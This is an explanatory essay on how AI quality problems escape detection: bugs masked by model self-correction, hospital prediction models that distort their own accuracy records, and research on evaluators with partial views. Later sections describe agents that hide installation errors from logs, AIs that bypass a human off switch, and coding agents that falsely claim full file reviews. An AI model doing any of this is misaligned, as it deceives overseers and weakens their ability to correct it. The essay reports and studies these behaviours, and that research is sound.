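If people's skills do fade, their repairs will get worse too. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now doing the work that gave them that practice. Suppose the translation editors no longer translate anything themselves and come to repair 80% of errors instead of 93%. With the program's error rate unchanged at 15%, the delivered error rate would rise from 1.05% to 3%, even though the editors still had time to spare.

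### Models that recover from their own mistakes

An AI system that corrects its own mistakes can make a technical fault hard to detect. Suppose a coding task takes 20 steps, and the model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 95% of its mistakes. About 1% of tasks fail. If a server fault triples the mistakes, about 3% fail. Without these corrections, the same fault would raise the failure rate from 18% to 46%, which would be much easier to notice.

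According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began complaining about worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes.

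One bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests. Even if the success rate on those had fallen from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would have dropped by only 0.24 percentage points, while a score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions typically varies by about one point by chance. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests made the problem much worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

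Some users had a far worse experience than these averages suggest. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so a user could get a series of poor answers while most others noticed nothing.

Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third had been hidden by a workaround, which engineers added in December 2024 after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, and the deeper bug it had been hiding began to affect users.

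Recovery only partly explains why the evaluations missed all this. Anthropic also blames noisy evaluations, confusing reports from different platforms, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations. It does not estimate how much each contributed. It decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which makes sense because tests that bypass the routing cannot detect bugs in it.

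A similar problem arose in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April, traces users' complaints to three changes. One, in March, lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Anthropic had judged from its tests that quality would suffer only slightly. Another, in April, was an instruction to write more briefly, which hurt the quality of the code. Several weeks of testing had shown no problem with the instruction, but Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them.

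The remaining change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and staff use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made it harder to reproduce.

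This bug did show up in the model's resource use, because the software could no longer reuse stored text efficiently. Anthropic believes this is why some users separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster.

OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, showed a similar pattern. Users complained of declining quality in autumn 2025, but the team saw no immediate evidence of it in its own use of the tool or its main product figures. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an investigation found several small faults and no single large one. Users also complained that tasks were taking longer, although measured response times had improved. In a few of these cases, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time on each attempt. Codex also sometimes responded to a failed edit by deleting the file and creating it again, which works if Codex finishes but can leave the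 user without the file if something interrupts it.

OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user, johnzfitch, describes tracing a fault in how Codex ran other programs to a release from 1 October 2025, which came out a month before OpenAI published its findings. He reported the cause in January 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

Users are sometimes wrong when they believe a model has declined. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes research by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng on 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The researchers concluded that people's standards had risen as they got used to better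 models. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, but there is little reason to think users have stopped adjusting their expectations.

It can be difficult to tell whether a model has got worse, as a complaint from October 2026 shows. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that Thariq Shihipar, who had just announced he was leaving the Claude Code team, publicly asked whether Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". LiveNerf, an independent tracker that gives the model the same 78 hard questions every day, had found no change up to the day before. But it had no result yet for the day of the post, and it keeps the amount of reasoning fixed, so it would have missed a change in that amount like the one Anthropic made in March.

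## How acting on predictions distorts the record of their accuracy

LiveNerf can give a model the same questions every day because asking them does not change the right answers. But people act on many predictions, which changes the outcome. Suppose an alert warns that a hospital patient is about to deteriorate, a nurse gives fluids, and the patient stays stable. The nurse knows that the alert prompted the treatment, but the data the hospital uses to check or retrain the model may contain only the alert and the outcome, where a prevented emergency looks the same as a false alarm.

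### Why a good model can look poor

A model's sensitivity is the share of bad outcomes that it flags in advance. Let $s$ be its true sensitivity, measured among patients who would deteriorate if nobody acted on the alerts, and let $q$ be the share of flagged emergencies that staff prevent. Out of 1,000 such patients, the model flags $1000s$, and $1000s(1-q)$ of those deteriorate anyway. So do the $1000(1-s)$ whom it misses. An analyst who has only the recorded outcomes will therefore calculate a sensitivity of

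$$\frac{s(1-q)}{s(1-q)+1-s}.$$

Here are two invented years at the same hospital, each with 1,000 patients who would deteriorate without an alert.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| Flagged emergencies that staff prevent | 50% | 10% |
| Recorded emergencies that the model flagged | 400 | 630 |
| Recorded emergencies that it missed | 200 | 300 |
| Observed sensitivity | 67% | 68% |

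In the first year, the model looks much worse than it is. By the second year, it has deteriorated and staff have almost stopped responding, yet its observed sensitivity is slightly higher. The total number of emergencies has risen from 600 to 930. The hospital could recognise the problem from this increase if it knew that 1,000 patients had been in danger each year. But it cannot count the emergencies that staff prevented, so it may attribute the increase to sicker patients.

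More outcome data of the same kind would not show the true sensitivity. If the observed sensitivity is 67%, the true sensitivity is 67% if staff prevent none of the flagged emergencies, 80% if they prevent half, and 95% if they prevent nine in ten.

False alarms are just as hard to count. Suppose the model also flags 800 patients each year who would have been fine anyway. In the first year, half of its 1,600 alerts are correct, but only a quarter come before a recorded emergency. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that such figures can undermine clinicians' trust in a model that is helping their patients. That loss of trust could lead staff to respond to fewer alerts in the second year, so more of the predicted emergencies happen and the share of alerts that come before one rises from 25% to 42%.

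In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued that the better a model and the treatment that follows it work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They also doubted that refitting the model to newer data is always the best response.

### Retraining on outcomes that the model has changed

A hospital that sees poor accuracy will want to retrain the model on recent records. Those records include patients who showed signs of danger but came to no harm because staff acted on an alert. A model trained on them may learn to underestimate the risk those signs indicate.

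Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated the effect of acting on predictions, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, then simulated staff using it by changing the recorded outcome to survival for some of the patients whose deaths it correctly predicted. They retrained the model on the altered records, keeping its sensitivity at 90%. After one retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, had fallen by between 9% and 39%.

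The upper figure may exaggerate the effect of successful treatment, because some of the loss may come from neglect of patients the model rated as safe. An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports a 39% drop, from 0.44 to 0.27, in a run where staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at that rate, and only a little further, to 0.41, when staff prevented half. These runs also assumed that neglect harmed 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe. If one patient in ten would otherwise die, 10,000 admissions would include 45 prevented deaths at the 5% rate and about 40 extra deaths from neglect.

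A model can also distort the data used to build other models. In the earlier version's New York records, 404 of the 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. If staff had used a model to predict these injuries and prevented half of those it correctly predicted, 185 deaths would have disappeared from the data used to build a new mortality model. In the published results, a mortality model built after a kidney model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.

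When staff used both models at once, acting on one model's prediction could change a patient's condition enough to make the other's prediction out of date. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating that worked in every case. They note that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how well it will work, so these percentages are not forecasts for any particular hospital.

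### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Acting on a prediction can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital treats only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who would benefit.

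Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and the other half have slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the fast-growing group and 60% of the slow-growing group survive for six months. Without it, survival falls to 20% in the fast-growing group and stays at 60% in the slow-growing group. The new policy lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%.

At the same time, the model's area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the patients with the worse prognosis now do even worse.

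The proof that this can happen covers a deliberately simple case, in which the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristic that the model uses each have only two possible values. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital favours patients with good prospects and the treatment never reduces survival, the AUC cannot fall. However accurate the model was on historical data, it is still harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it.

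van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each situation that these conditions allow.

| Policy before the model | Patients treated now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | High risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | High risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Low risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Low risk | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would remove some that were saving lives. The table is only a rough guide for real hospitals, because the AUC can also change if the mix of patients changes.

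Comparing predicted with observed risks (a calibration check) would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The same paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it cannot have improved treatment decisions. Such a model either did not change who received treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

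Retraining would remove even that clue. The new model would predict 20% survival for the fast-growing group, in line with the latest records, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same loop with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. In their example, a model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient goes without it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival.

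Both examples are hypothetical, and neither paper identifies a hospital where this has happened. But in numerical experiments by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some models harmed patients while their AUC rose, even though the treatment effects were not extreme. Doctors use some predictions in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that is unlikely to help. Whether it harms any of them depends on how they would have responded to the treatment, which the score's accuracy does not measure.

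### Recording what staff did

The most direct remedy is to record whether staff acted on each prediction. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to do this to keep predictive models viable. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice, since a model that seems inaccurate may be a success if clinicians usually follow it. Current practice falls well short of this. TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to say how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that clinicians' checks on deployed models are often infrequent, manual and based on average performance.

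Keeping such a record takes staff time. The record may also show that a nurse gave fluids after an alert, but not whether the nurse would have given them without the alert or whether the patient would have deteriorated without the fluids, and the nurse may not know these things either.

Simple corrections to the record, such as excluding treated patients, can make the estimate worse. Suppose that in the first year of the hospital example, staff treated three quarters of the flagged patients, and treatment prevented two thirds of the emergencies those patients would otherwise have had. That gives the same $q$ of 50%. If an analyst excludes all treated patients, 200 flagged and 200 missed emergencies remain. The observed sensitivity is then 50%, which is further from the true 80% than the estimate that ignores treatment.

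In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, excluding or flagging patients whose predictions staff had acted on did not fully restore the retrained models' performance. The problem can also affect research that uses old records. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a study of emergency triage, acknowledges that rapid treatment after a severe rating may prevent the bad outcome and make the rating look wrong. The researchers therefore allowed predictions to change only towards greater severity, and say that fully addressing the problem would require a prospective study.

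Some systems use a second AI model as a judge to screen outputs before they reach anyone. Nobody can observe what a rejected output would have led to, so reviewers who saw only accepted outputs would never find good advice that the judge had blocked. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that clinicians review samples of both accepted and rejected outputs.

### Estimating what would have happened without the alert

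If records show which patients were treated, an analyst can try to estimate how those patients would have fared without treatment. One method is to count untreated patients more than once, so that they also represent similar patients who were treated. In the hospital example, staff left a quarter of the flagged patients untreated, so each of those patients counts four times. The 200 emergencies among them become 800. Adding the 200 missed emergencies brings the total to 1,000, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%.

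This works only if the untreated patients are otherwise like the treated ones. Nurses may have skipped patients who looked well, without recording why. If that meant only 100 emergencies occurred among the untreated patients, the same calculation would give $400/600$, or 67%. The estimate is also unreliable when staff treat nearly everyone. If they left only 1% of the 1,600 flagged patients untreated, 16 people would have to represent the other 1,584.

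Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, avoid these weights because the chance of treatment is hard to estimate while clinicians' trust in a model keeps changing. Instead, they check whether the relationship between predicted and actual risk has changed among untreated patients only. For example, if 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to deteriorate, they check whether 30% still do. Unlike overall accuracy, this comparison need not change just because staff start treating more high-risk patients. The method raises an alarm when the accumulated deviations become too large.

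The method is valid under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared untreated. An analyst can weaken this assumption by comparing patients who also have other recorded characteristics in common, but unrecorded reasons for treatment would still violate it.

The other assumption allows for unrecorded reasons, provided that the bias they cause stays constant. If $Y_0$ is the outcome without treatment and $p$ the predicted risk, the difference

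$$\mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid p] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0 \mid p, \text{untreated}]$$

must not change over time. Suppose nurses treat patients who look unwell, so that among patients with a true risk of 30%, only 20% of the untreated deteriorate. If the true risk rises to 40% and the difference remains 10 points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 30%, and the analyst can detect the change. If the nurses meanwhile become better at spotting who is in danger, the difference may grow to 20 points. The rate among untreated patients then stays at 20% and hides the increase.

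Feng and colleagues found that the method's power to detect a real change fell by 30% in the worst violation of this assumption they simulated. They consider that case unlikely because clinicians would have to change their behaviour at exactly the moment the model gets worse.

Too much trust in the model also delayed the alarm in one simulation, where clinicians treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. The alarm took much longer to sound when the underlying risk had changed most among high-risk patients, because few of those patients remained untreated. When risk had changed just as much among low-risk patients, trust made little difference.

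Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records of surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. An alarm sounded in late 2020, and the data suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had altered its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery and patients' general health. The researchers could not tell from the alarm alone which of these changes was responsible. The test was easier than monitoring a model in use, because nobody had acted on this model's predictions.

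*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a more recent method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which looks for changes in a stream of data and also tests whether the model's own influence caused them.

Developers can instead build models that estimate how a patient would do with and without treatment. This would suit the radiotherapy decision much better than a single survival figure. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such models need high-quality data, ideally from randomised trials. Developers who use ordinary hospital records have to assume they have accounted for every important reason why some patients were treated and others were not.

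### Withholding alerts at random

The hospital can estimate both unknowns without these assumptions if it withholds some alerts at random. Suppose its computer withholds the alert for a random tenth of the 1,600 patients flagged in the first year. Those 160 patients receive the care they would have had without the model, and about 80 of them deteriorate, compared with about 40 in an equally large group whose alerts reached the staff. The alerts halved the number of emergencies, so the estimate of $q$ is 50%. The 80 emergencies in a tenth of the flagged patients imply about 800 among all flagged patients if no alerts had reached the staff, so the estimate of $s$ is 80%.

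Getting this information means allowing about 40 emergencies that alerts would have prevented. Withholding only one alert in a hundred would reduce that number to about four. But the estimate would then depend on 16 patients, and chance could easily produce six or ten emergencies instead of eight.

The ethical objection is serious because the hospital would deliberately withhold its computer's warning about a particular patient from people who could help. Gaps in information are usually accidental. Balcarcel and colleagues write that randomised trials of predictive models may be impractical for reasons that include ethics, cost and the years they can take, during which the model may become outdated. *When Predictions Shape Reality* also notes that it is difficult to set aside patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts.

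The main reply is that, before a trial, nobody knows whether acting on the alerts does more good than harm. An alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who do not need them. In the radiotherapy example, patients would have been safer without the model. If the hospital lacks the staff or equipment to introduce alerts everywhere at once, it can also choose at random which wards get them first, since some would have to wait anyway.

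van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial of this type, which randomises caregivers instead of patients, the best way to test whether a model is safe to use. Randomising caregivers also avoids asking a nurse to follow alerts for some patients while treating the others as if the alerts did not exist. A simple comparison of patients before and after the model arrives would require no withholding, but it would mix up the model's effects with everything else that changed at the time.

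The reply becomes weaker once there is good evidence that the alerts help. Feng and colleagues cite research in which a sepsis alert system called TREWS reduced organ failure and deaths in hospital. It would be hard to defend continuing to withhold its alerts from high-risk patients just to keep the accuracy figures undistorted. An old trial does not guarantee that the benefit will last, because clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their earlier experience with it. This means $q$ can change even if the software does not.

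It therefore seems reasonable for a hospital to withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients when it introduces a model, and to do so again only when there is doubt about whether the model still helps. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test that uses a limited number of cases to determine whether predictions are affecting outcomes, and explains how to repeat it as conditions change. A hospital could also withhold alerts only from patients just above the alert threshold, who probably have less to lose. That would be easier to justify, but it would reveal little about the patients at highest risk, whose treatment can most delay the discovery that a model has got worse.

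## When an AI system sees more than the people who judge it

An AI agent's work usually leaves a complete record, but the people who judge the work may see only part of it. If developers then train the agent on those judgments, it can learn to do well on the part people see and badly on the rest.

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two attempts at a task and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores attempts, and then train the AI system to earn high scores. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of an attempt $s$. The usual assumption is that an evaluator prefers $s$ to another attempt $s'$ with probability

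$$\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[G(s)-G(s')]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability and $\beta$ measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better attempt. Equal values make the choice a coin toss, and a large difference makes it almost certain. With enough comparisons, developers can work out how much better one attempt is than another, and therefore which behaviour is best.

This reasoning fails under partial observability, when evaluators see only some of the facts that determine the outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose users can rate its answers without seeing the web pages it can read. Such evaluators have to judge each attempt by how good it looks, which is its expected value given what they see and what they believe about the rest. RLHF then trains the system to maximise this apparent value, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$.

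### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong about an attempt in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error $E^{+}$ and the underestimation error $E^{-}$ as

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\bigl(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\bigr), \qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\bigl(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\bigr).$$

They then compare the behaviour that training produces with the best possible behaviour. Deceptive inflation occurs if the trained behaviour has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value, which means it looks better partly because people overrate it more.

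Overjustification occurs when the trained system has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value. The system does more to correct people's doubts about its work than is worthwhile. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

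If training selects a behaviour that looks better than the best one but is worth less, people must be overestimating its value more than they would the best behaviour's, underestimating it less, or both. This follows because average apparent value equals average true value plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Either failure can occur without the system intending to mislead anyone.

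### A log file with a missing entry

Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only the log. The driver earns 1 point, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed installation subtracts 5. The agent can stop after the driver, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with any errors hidden from the log. Hiding a failure subtracts one more point, because the evaluator would want to know about it.

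A log that mentions only the driver is ambiguous. If the agent stopped there, its work is worth 1. If CUDA failed and the log omits the error, the work is worth $1-5-1=-5$. An evaluator who puts the probability of an omitted failure at $q$ will value the work at $1-6q$.

| What the agent does | True value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | True value, suspicious evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
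|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and omits errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the trusting evaluator, CUDA has a 50% chance of working and $q$ is 50%. The evaluator values a failure at −4 if it appears in the log and −2 if it doesn't, so training selects the agent that omits errors. In this case of deceptive inflation, the evaluator overrates that agent by 1.5 points on average.

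In the example with the suspicious evaluator, CUDA has a 10% chance of working and $q$ is 90%. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but then the evaluator will probably suspect a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an agent that tries CUDA and logs the likely failure, which scores 3.5 points lower than stopping would. This is overjustification, because the agent tries CUDA mainly to show that it is not hiding anything.

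Adjusting the evaluator's suspicion would not solve the problem. The agent benefits from omitting errors unless $q$ exceeds five sixths, or about 83%. If CUDA has a 10% chance of working, a less suspicious evaluator will teach the agent to omit errors and a more suspicious one will teach it to make the pointless attempt, so the agent won't learn to stop at any value of $q$.

An agent can also get credit for work it never did. In another of the paper's examples, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no log entry. Python alone is worth 1, Python with NumPy is worth 6, and a failed attempt reduces the total to 0. An attempt succeeds half the time, so trying is worth 3 on average. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without errors means NumPy is installed, stopping after Python appears to be worth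 5.5. Trying appears to be worth only 2.75, because half of all attempts leave an error in the log, so training selects the agent that does not try.

Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, but in the NumPy example, four of the tested settings gave results that differed from the prediction.

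### What evaluators believe, and whether training can allow for it

The theory lets evaluators hold any belief about what they cannot see, accurate or not, but assumes the belief stays fixed as the AI changes. Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how the AI behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would give correct feedback without seeing anything. In the CUDA example, once the agent always omits errors, every log that mentions only the driver hides a failure. An evaluator who discovered this would raise $q$ to 100%, and omitting errors would no longer get the agent better feedback. Deceptive inflation therefore depends on people's trust lagging behind changes in the system, as it might when developers update a model often.

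The theory also idealises evaluators by assuming that they consider everything that might have happened and choose according to the expected value. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not do this, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

As their main remedy, Lang and colleagues propose including the evaluators' beliefs in the learning algorithm. If developers know that an evaluator suspects a hidden failure half the time, they can ask which true values would have led to the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on both examples, with two levels of belief in each. The method found the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none.

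The exception was the CUDA example with the trusting evaluator. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have recorded an error, so we cannot tell from the evaluator's choices whether a success with full logging is worth more than a success without it. Many sets of values fit those choices equally well, including some that reward an agent for leaving errors out of the log, and more comparisons would not settle which set is right. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck because it involved the same ambiguity.

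The remedy also requires developers to know what evaluators believe, which varies from person to person. Where no ambiguity remains, a small mistake about those beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values, so rough knowledge may be enough.

Lang and colleagues also suggest having people examine some attempts in full, at greater expense, and judge the rest from partial evidence. For the CUDA agent, people would inspect the computer after some of the installations. Another suggestion is to let evaluators ask the system about what they cannot see, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model reveal what it represents internally. Even a complete record helps only people who can interpret it, and they may not be able to when there is what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding.

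### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

In the log examples, the AI system pursues the wrong target because the evaluator sees too little. Missing information can also lead an AI with exactly the right target to bypass a human decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game between a human and an AI assistant.

The game extends one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The human and the AI receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest, but each privately observes some facts about the situation. The AI can take a proposed action, switch itself off, or wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. In the 2017 game, the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI with a rational human partner never loses anything by waiting. Garber and colleagues drop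 the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files, and the AI has code for the job. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI knows whether the code was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

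| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. On version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so the human switches the AI off. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the human allows it. The average payoff over both versions is 1.

The AI can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. If the human still makes the same choices, the average payoff rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$, the best the pair can achieve. The improvement comes from legacy code on version 1.0, which the human would switch off but would want to run if they could see it. The AI avoids the off switch because it shares the human's goal and can see what the human cannot.

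The AI should still leave some decisions to the human, because the average payoff would be only 0.5 if it never consulted them. In this model, an AI has reason to defer only because people know things it does not, so an AI that knew everything the human knew would never need to wait.

### More information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show that an AI can wait less often when the human knows more. In a variant of the file game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is one of two types. When the human knows only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait, which earns 1 on average. When the human knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which earns 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

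This happens because better information can make a different division of labour worthwhile. The type of code that the AI runs without asking is worth running on average and does little harm when it fails. The other type crashes version 1.0 but works on the other versions, so it needs a human who can tell version 1.0 from 1.1.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI more messages to choose from can also make it wait less, though it never lowers the best possible payoff. In the most extreme games they construct, adding one message makes an AI that always waited hardly ever wait.

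In an invented game with three types of code and three versions, all equally likely, a few messages can reduce deference. Again, only the AI knows the code and only the human knows the version.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Version 2 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Version 3 | −1 | −5 | −5 |

If the AI cannot send messages, it should always wait. The human then allows the code on versions 1 and 2, for an average payoff of 8/9. Running code A without asking would lower the average to 7/9, because code A is slightly harmful on version 3.

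Suppose the AI can send one of two messages before it acts. Its best plan is to run code A without asking and use the messages to tell the human whether any other code is B or C. The human then allows B only on version 1 and C only on version 2, which raises the payoff to 11/9. Always waiting would yield at most 10/9, because two messages cannot distinguish three types of code. With a third message, the AI could distinguish all three and get 12/9 by always waiting, so it would again have a reason to defer.

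Some of these effects arise because the AI's waiting gives the human information. In the original file game, a human who knows the AI's plan can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who draws no such inferences. Giving that human more information can still make the AI wait less, and can even lower the payoff, so an AI with the same goal as the human could do better if the human knew less.

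Even an AI that bypasses the off switch only when doing so raises the human's own payoff can be a concern. Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants, so an AI that maximises it may act without asking when the person would have objected. Designers may therefore want to accept a lower payoff in exchange for more deference.

The model is very simple, with a single round, a rational human and no penalty for asking the human. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their results show that a shared goal does not guarantee deference, but they are not evidence that any current system avoids shutdown for this reason.

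### How accurately agents report their own work

Lang and colleagues assume that people judge an AI by traces of its work, such as a log, and not by what it tells them about that work. But someone who delegates a long task to an agent may read little except its final report.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, found that training on human feedback raised evaluators' error rates. Lang and colleagues cite it as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation.

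More recent tests compare what agents report with what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service for a security audit or a collection of mathematical proofs to check. Every set was small enough for the model to process in full. The researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review and did not pressure it to hide anything.

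The researchers used the agent's record of actions to determine which files it had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or did not disclose that it had missed anything.

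| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not disclose a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it often didn't disclose gaps in what it had read. A reader who takes silence to mean that the agent read everything would give it undeserved credit, like the evaluator who assumes that NumPy is available. A benchmark that counted only false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as one of the most honest models.

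The false claims also hid mistakes. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but most reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report admitted its gaps. Three of the tested models come from the same developer as this judge, so small differences between developers may not mean much. The count of missed files does not depend on the judge.

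False reports are also common in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The comparable figure for the file reviews is about 55%, if the total includes complete reviews. The reviews may have been harder to finish than typical programming tasks, and the two studies looked for different kinds of claim.

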